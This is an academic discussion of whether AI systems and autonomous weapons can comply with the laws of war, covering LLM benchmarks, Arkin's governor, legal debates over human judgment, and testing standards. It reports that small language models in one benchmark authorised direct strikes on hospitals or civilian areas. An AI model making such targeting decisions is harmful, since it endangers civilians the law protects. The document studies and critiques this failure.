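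Large language models are trained on huge quantities of text, including much writing about the laws of war, and researchers have begun to test how well the models apply it. *WARBENCH* (2026) presents them with 136 military scenarios and scores how far their decisions comply with the law. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, scored highest at 92.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on portable devices, scored 31.0%. Small models often authorised direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without any sign of recognising that the law protects them. The strongest models made subtler mistakes, occasionally misjudging proportionality when they had to balance several competing objectives. A model's refusal rate did not predict its compliance, and Opus 4.6 refused only 8.1% of the questions despite its high score.

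A score of 92% shows remarkable progress since 2013, when Anderson and Waxman thought that engineers could barely conceptualise the problem. But the score covers the laws of war in general rather than proportionality specifically, and a written scenario supplies facts that a weapon would have to establish for itself.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) has 519 multiple-choice prompts drawn from the American military's law of war guidance, rules of engagement and ethics regulation, and records both accuracy and refusals. These prompts can test whether a model can identify the rule and apply it to clear cases, but they can't cover cases on which reasonable commanders would disagree, because those cases have no agreed answer.

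*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is designed with that difficulty in mind. It places models in simulated conflicts and counts how often each one strikes a purely civilian target, which it treats as an apparent breach of distinction. It also counts strikes on dual-use infrastructure, such as a power station that serves both civilians and the military. A high count of dual-use strikes shows that a model often chooses attacks that call for a careful proportionality assessment, but not that those attacks are illegal.

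*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a joint proportionality assessment in which the machine advises a human planner instead of deciding alone. The human's skill was set to 0.50 and the machine's to 0.40. The pair at first struck a lawful balance, but under high uncertainty the military advantage turned sharply negative while the expected collateral damage stayed high. Because both partners were variables in a mathematical model, the result reflects the designers' choice of equations and is weak evidence about real planning teams. To test the weighing itself, researchers would have to give the same close cases to a model and to a panel of experienced commanders and lawyers, and see whether the model's answers fell within the range of the panel's.

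### Hard rules and their cost

Anderson and Waxman thought a state could field a lawful weapon without first solving this problem. They expected responsible states to begin with hard rules, meaning simple limits stricter than the law. Their example in the Hoover paper was a weapon that may not fire, or must query a human operator first, if it detects any person within a set distance of the target. In the handbook chapter, Anderson and Waxman (2017) suggested a weapon that, "instead of proportionality", would follow a rule to hold its fire if it detected any civilians.

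The 2017 rule is much harder to program than the earlier one, because a weapon that holds its fire for civilians has to tell them from fighters, which brings back the whole problem of distinction. Under the earlier rule, the weapon holds its fire for any person and needs only to detect people. But that rule severely limits what the weapon can attack. It could not attack infantry at all, and it would have to spare the ammunition dump because of the farmer, although the law would allow the attack. An enemy who learned of the rule could protect a radar by posting a man beside it.

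The requirement is also harder to meet with larger weapons. Under the prototype's invented figures, a Hellfire would need a clear circle 20 feet in radius. The 500-pound bomb would need one 2,000 feet in radius, which covers nearly half a square mile, so few targets near a town would qualify.

A hard rule still leaves some judgements to make. Sensors may miss a family in a cellar, so people may be present even when the weapon detects none. Under the treaty, damage to civilian objects also counts, but a rule about people would let the weapon demolish an empty school next to its target without weighing that damage. A careful military would need another hard rule for buildings, and each added rule would further reduce the number of attacks the weapon could make.

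With hard rules, Anderson and Waxman end up close to Wagner. He thought the law confined autonomous weapons to places with hardly any civilians, and a weapon with a strict enough rule could operate in few other places. But Wagner thought this restriction made the weapons ineffective for most of modern war, while Anderson and Waxman had in mind missile defence and undersea warfare, where it would matter little. They regarded fully programming proportionality as a long-term research project.

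### Why precautions may be harder

Proportionality applies to an attack already proposed, whereas the duty to take precautions requires an attacker to look for better ones. Under Article 57, those who plan an attack must also do everything feasible to verify the target, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

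The taxi in Arkin's simulation shows how much of this a search can leave out. The governor varied the weapon, its aim and the release position, but not the time. A human planner might have waited a few minutes to see whether the taxi drove off, or asked whether another drone could catch the convoy on an emptier road. The list of such options has no natural end, and to consider them a machine would need to predict what the driver and the convoy were about to do, and to know what other forces were available and how long the mission could wait.

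This is why Anderson and colleagues suspected that precautions might be the hardest rule, and left the planning to commanders. They expected that a fully autonomous weapon would at least need to be able to break off an attack where feasible, even during launch. Soldiers who carry out one part of an operation often know little about the rest and cannot revise the operation's precautions, and in principle the law would require no more of a machine in the same position. They considered a machine that planned and executed whole attacks independently "a long way away, if not entirely fanciful".

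### Code as evidence

In a footnote to the 2012 draft, Anderson and Waxman predicted that programming proportionality would open it to legal challenge. Courts had almost never questioned a commander's good-faith judgement of proportionality, which the pair likened to an "untouched black box". If software estimated the harm, lawyers in a war crimes trial or a civil suit over dead civilians could demand the code and the methods used to set the algorithm. Anderson and Waxman expected such challenges to become routine, even where the machine only advised a commander who made the final decision.

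The governor would be unusually clear evidence in court. A lawyer for the taxi driver's family could point to the table, ask who had put the convoy at level 2, and ask why level 2 allowed any civilian deaths. Commanders rarely face such exact questions because they rarely leave such a record. The record would help anyone who wants to hold an army to the law, but it also gives the army a reason not to write the number down. If the software had instead learned its exchange rate from past decisions, the lawyer would receive a very large file of numerical weights and need an expert to infer the rate from the system's behaviour.

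## Whether legal judgment can be reduced to code

Anderson and Waxman never claimed to know how to program proportionality. They claimed that nobody had shown it to be impossible. Their argument runs through the Hoover paper, the 2014 article and the handbook chapter, and it has three premises:

1. The laws of war judge conduct and its effects, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine took the decision.
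2. Whether a machine can comply is therefore a question about its capability.
3. Nobody can now rule out that machines will one day be capable enough.

In the Hoover paper, Anderson and Waxman concluded that predictions of permanent failure are "mostly empirical" claims about technology, and that the "radical skepticism" behind them is unjustified. They granted that autonomous weapons may never meet the standard. If their argument is sound, it removes one reason for a ban, but it would not justify fielding a weapon.

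Anderson and Waxman wrote "mostly" because they suspected that many who predict failure also believe a machine should not decide to kill, however well it performs. They treated that moral view separately and thought it difficult to argue with, since people either accept the principle or do not.

### Whether the law requires a person to decide

Anderson and Waxman defended neutrality between people and machines largely on moral grounds. They wrote that the ability to behave consistently in a certain way and "to a specified level of performance" matters more than whether the "package" it comes in is human or machine. They predicted that people would accept self-driving cars and surgical robots once these proved safer than human drivers and surgeons, and would then expect the same of weapons.

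Asaro had already challenged this in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), a reply to their first essay. He separated the empirical question of whether a machine could perform acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to make such decisions at all. He thought the law itself answered the moral question, because it presupposes human combatants and gives them a duty to consider the lives at stake rather than a calculation to perform. He concluded that a person would have to review each use of force beforehand, even if the machine measurably outperformed people. He saw no loss in this, because a machine that good could advise the soldier.

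Article 57 of the treaty gives Asaro some support, since it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters had people in mind. But it doesn't settle how often those people must decide. Suppose a commander switches on a weapon for six hours over a valley, and it destroys twelve vehicles. A person planned and decided on the attack if the whole operation counts as one, but if there were twelve attacks, nobody considered any of them individually. Anderson and colleagues expected commanders to keep judging the likely presence of civilians, the military advantage and the weapon's limitations before using it. Those judgments meet Asaro's objection only if the whole operation counts as one attack.

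Two Israeli law professors, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti (2016), found a duty to deliberate in another branch of law, administrative law. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, they treated modern war as an exercise of executive power over individuals, and so as subject to administrative law's principles. One of these forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion by binding themselves in advance instead of considering each case. A licensing officer who rejects every applicant under 25 without reading the forms breaks this rule, even if most of the rejections are sensible.

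Lieblich presented the argument to a UN meeting in Geneva that April. His *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016) linked the principle to the duty in Article 57 to take "constant care" to spare civilians. He read this as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing. An autonomous weapon's program fixes its response before anyone knows the facts. He thought the commander's discretion in deploying the weapon did not solve this problem. If the commander could foresee exactly what the weapon would do, it would be too crude to satisfy the law. Without that foresight, the commander would not have decided the case at hand. A weapon that the commander can adjust up to the last minute may not be autonomous.

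This argument is too hasty for settings where the law requires little of a weapon. A simple, predictable system that attacks submarines in otherwise empty water might comply because the setting is simple. Lieblich replied that some discretion is necessary even where only combatants are present, because a wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target. The argument may also be too broad. A cruise missile can fly for an hour after launch, and its crew may be unable to recall it, yet few lawyers would call every such launch arbitrary. Lieblich could answer that a person at least chose that particular target.

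Lieblich's conclusion is also conditional on machines lacking "human-like metacognition", the ability to think about their own thinking. So his argument still depends on what machines can do, but the capability he requires is more demanding than accurate targeting and much harder to measure.

*Programmed to Obey* (2025) makes an objection that would apply even if machines performed well. The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but do not require them, so a soldier may decline to shoot an enemy who is bathing in a river, though the shot would be lawful. Arkin's governor has no step for declining a lawful shot. It fires whenever an order obliges it to, no prohibition applies and the expected harm is within the limit. Engineers could add a rule about bathing soldiers, but the objection would still apply to occasions for mercy that nobody had thought to list.

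In the handbook chapter, Anderson and Waxman accepted that a machine's decision to kill might diminish the dignity of the person killed. They thought that at some point this concern mattered less than clearly reducing deaths and damage. Lieblich likewise noted that anyone who objects on principle must be willing to accept more deaths to keep a person in charge. No experiment can determine how many more would be acceptable. The neutrality premise is a defensible reading of the present law, which does not expressly ban machine decisions, but tests of machines cannot show that the law ought to stay neutral.

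### Rules, examples and judgment

If the law is neutral, the next dispute is whether a machine can exercise legal judgment. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the critics' core objection is still that technical limitations prevent computers from exercising the human-level judgment needed to tell lawful from unlawful targets.

Asaro's example was the civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities and so loses protection from attack. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be specifically designed to do so in support of one side and to the detriment of another. Under the guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part, while one who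 drives it from a factory to a port is not, even though the trucks may look identical. Asaro concluded that applying the principle of distinction requires interpretation, unlike applying the rules of chess.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that moral judgment is not codifiable, meaning that no list of rules captures it. People can follow a rule and still go badly wrong in a case its author did not foresee, and they need judgment to notice. The three philosophers thought robots could only follow rules, so they concluded that robots could not replicate moral judgment even in principle. The argument also applies to legal rules that use words such as "excessive" or "feasible".

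The objection that moral judgment cannot be codified fits Arkin's governor well, because the governor's constraints are a list of rules. Whether it applies to a system that learns from examples depends on what "codify" means. If it means writing down principles that someone could apply without further judgment, the objection does not apply to a neural network, because nobody writes its principles down. If it means producing any procedure that a computer can run, the network is code as well. The philosophers would then have to show that human judgment does something no computer could reproduce, and the difficulty of writing down ethical principles does not show that.

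Purves and his co-authors also argued that moral judgment may require imagination, or experiences with a particular feel, which they thought no robot could have. Legally, this lack matters only if it makes the machine's decisions worse. They also objected that even if a machine's decisions might be just as good, it could not make them for the right reasons. They compared it with a soldier who joins a just war out of racial hatred but kills only lawful targets. Most people would find something wrong with that soldier, but a court applying the rules of distinction and proportionality would find no violation, which suggests that this objection belongs more to ethics than to law.

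Some of the technical assumptions behind these arguments no longer hold. In 2012 Asaro wrote that even artificially intelligent weapons would have to be pre-programmed, with "highly limited capabilities for learning and adaptation at best". Language models now apply the written laws of war to scenarios that nobody programmed them for, and some score highly. These advances weaken the point about trucks less, because even a model that understood the guidance perfectly would still need information about where the ammunition is going.

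A learned system is harder to inspect than the governor, however. When the governor blocks an attack, an engineer can read the constraint that stopped it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that people may be unable to predict what a complex system will decide, follow its reasoning at the time or reconstruct it afterwards. They replied that operators of today's military equipment seldom know how it works either, and need only a general understanding of what it can and cannot do. That is reasonable, but people can gain that understanding of a learned system only by testing it. Replacing written rules with examples therefore weakens the objection that legal judgment cannot be written as rules, but makes testing much more important.

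### Compassion and predictions about the future

Human Rights Watch brought the prediction that machines would never comply with the laws of war to its widest audience. Its *Losing Humanity* (2012) imagined a mother running after her two children to stop them playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, while a fully autonomous weapon might detect only someone running towards it and two armed individuals. The organisation also argued that machines would lack compassion, which it regarded as a check on killing, and warned that a dictator could use such weapons against a population that human troops would refuse to shoot.

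Anderson and colleagues answered that much of the law of armed conflict exists to address the effects of soldiers' emotions, starting with fear, anger and vengeance. They quoted the Red Cross committee's 2011 observation that the loss of colleagues "is not an issue for a robot". This shows that removing emotion from a decision can help civilians as well as harm them, but it does not answer the example of the mother, where fellow feeling helps the soldier understand what is happening, and it does not address the dictator at all. AI systems that interpret images can now often recognise a children's game, which they could not do in 2012. A military would still have to measure how often they failed at long range, in smoke or when the children were half hidden.

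The two sides also disputed how much Human Rights Watch had claimed. One passage of *Losing Humanity* reports an "initial evaluation" that such robots "would appear to be incapable" of following the key principles of the law. Another states without qualification that they would be unable to meet legal standards. In the handbook chapter, Anderson and Waxman quoted the cautious passage but described it as a flat claim about all future technology. By May 2014 the organisation had softened its language. In its *Statement on International Humanitarian Law*, which Bonnie Docherty delivered at the UN meeting in Geneva, it saw "little prospect" of compliance and called new law the best solution.

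Anderson and Waxman successfully answer the claim that machines could never comply with the laws of war. Nobody in 2012 had grounds for ruling out every future machine, and developments in AI since then have made doing so look even less justified. But Lieblich pointed out a weakness in their reply: anyone can answer any doubt about machines with an optimistic hypothesis about future technology. Arkin's idea of a testable hypothesis has the same problem if the hypothesis has no date. One successful weapon would prove that machines can comply, but a hundred failed ones would not prove that they can't, because the next might succeed. The claim becomes properly testable only when it specifies a system, a task and a place.

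Human Rights Watch has since broadened its case to cover police use as well as war. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues mainly from human rights law, which also applies in peacetime.

### What would count as passing

An empirical question is one that observation could answer. Observation yields a number or a record of behaviour, but somebody still has to decide what result would be good enough. Asaro made this complaint in 2012, when he wrote that neither the technology nor the metric for judging it existed yet.

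Anderson and Waxman mentioned one possible metric, an "ethical Turing test". In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether a questioner could tell its written answers from a person's. In the ethical version, a human and a machine act behind a veil, and an observer tries to tell from their behaviour which is which. Anderson and Waxman used the test to illustrate what sceptics think no machine could do, and did not propose it as a legal standard. It would make a poor standard because it measures how closely a machine resembles a person. A machine that copied soldiers' lapses would pass, while one that spared civilians far more reliably than any soldier would fail because the observer would soon identify it.

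Arkin's standard was the conduct of human soldiers, which he judged partly from the Surgeon General's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, which covered hitting or kicking them and damaging property when it was not necessary. Arkin reproduced further findings:

| Response in the survey | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
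| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The survey's figures are disturbing, but they cover only attitudes and admitted misconduct. The survey did not measure how often troops mistook a civilian for a fighter or approved an attack that would do excessive harm, so it provides no baseline for judging a machine's targeting errors. Frightened infantry may also be the wrong comparison. Asaro pointed out that remotely operated weapons already take soldiers out of immediate danger and relieve much of the pressure on them, without automating the decision to kill. A machine that outperformed a soldier under fire might still do worse than a rested remote operator with a good camera.

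Measured reliability in a stated environment is the most workable standard, and the closest to what the two lawyers wanted from weapons reviews. If a weapon makes a serious error with probability p in each decision, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A weapon that errs once in a hundred decisions would complete a hundred trials without an error 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error. They would have to run the trials in conditions like those of the mission, and repeat them for a different mission. They would also have to allow for an enemy who studies the weapon and changes his behaviour, which makes past trials a weaker guide than they would be for a car.

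Such trials can measure the error rate, but they cannot establish whether one error in a thousand is acceptable. The law requires reasonable judgment and gives no figure. The question is therefore only partly "empirical", because choosing the permitted error rate means deciding how much risk to impose on civilians.

### Testing where lawyers disagree

Counting errors also requires knowing the right answers. Lawyers can supply them for clear cases, such as an attack on a working hospital with no military use, but often not for close questions of proportionality. For those, testers might accept any answer within the range reasonable commanders would give.

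That standard is looser than it looks. Suppose three commanders consider the same three close cases, and each would refuse a different attack. Two of the three would then approve each attack. A machine that approved all three attacks would stay within the range each time, even though each commander would have refused one. Testers would have to look at the pattern across many cases as well as at each answer.

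Some tests of a machine's legal judgment don't require knowing the right answer to each case. If a machine refuses an attack, it should also refuse when the only change is that more civilians are present. If it approves an attack, it should not refuse merely because the target has become more valuable. Changing the civilians' religion or language should make no difference. A machine that fails any of these tests has made an error, whatever the right answer was in the original case. Passing them shows that a machine is consistent but not that it is lawful, because a machine that gave almost no weight to civilian lives could pass them all.

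### Correct code and correct law

Engineers can sometimes do better than trials by using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must do. For Arkin's landmark rule, they might prove that the governor never releases a weapon while the software lists an identified target as near a cultural landmark. The proof would cover every possible run of the program, including those nobody had simulated.

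A proof that the software meets its specification would not show that the specification states the law. Suppose a programmer writes that an attack is forbidden if it is expected to kill more than ten civilians. Engineers could prove that the weapon follows this rule perfectly, and it would still break the law by killing nine civilians to destroy an empty truck. Lawyers have to compare the rule with the treaty and argue over what the treaty means, and they may have to do so again because later judgments can change the accepted meaning. The proof also would not show that the facts on the software's list are true, which has to be tested in trials of the sensors. A learned system often has no written statement of the law to verify.

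"Mostly empirical" describes the sensor trials well, but not the comparison between formula and treaty. Anderson and Waxman recognised that the weights are partly an ethical choice, and expected lawyers, engineers and commanders to discuss the settings. But they left this out of their reply to the sceptics, in which success or failure appears to depend on technology alone.

### A treaty could change the question

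The neutrality premise describes current law, and states can change it. The 2026 agenda of a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons included proposals and options for a framework to govern these weapons. It listed the existing protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as an example. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

A treaty could make Anderson and Waxman's argument irrelevant to the states that joined it. If the treaty required a person to judge each attack, a machine's capability would no longer determine whether its use was lawful, just as a skilled driver still breaks the law by driving without a licence. The treaty would not prove that Anderson and Waxman had misread existing law, because they always described a ban as new law.

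A treaty's effect would depend heavily on its wording. The Pentagon's 2012 directive called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A treaty with the same wording might change very little, since a commander's decision to switch the weapon on could satisfy it. Asaro proposed requiring an informed human decision "in each and every use of force", and under that rule the commander in the valley would have had to consider all twelve vehicles.
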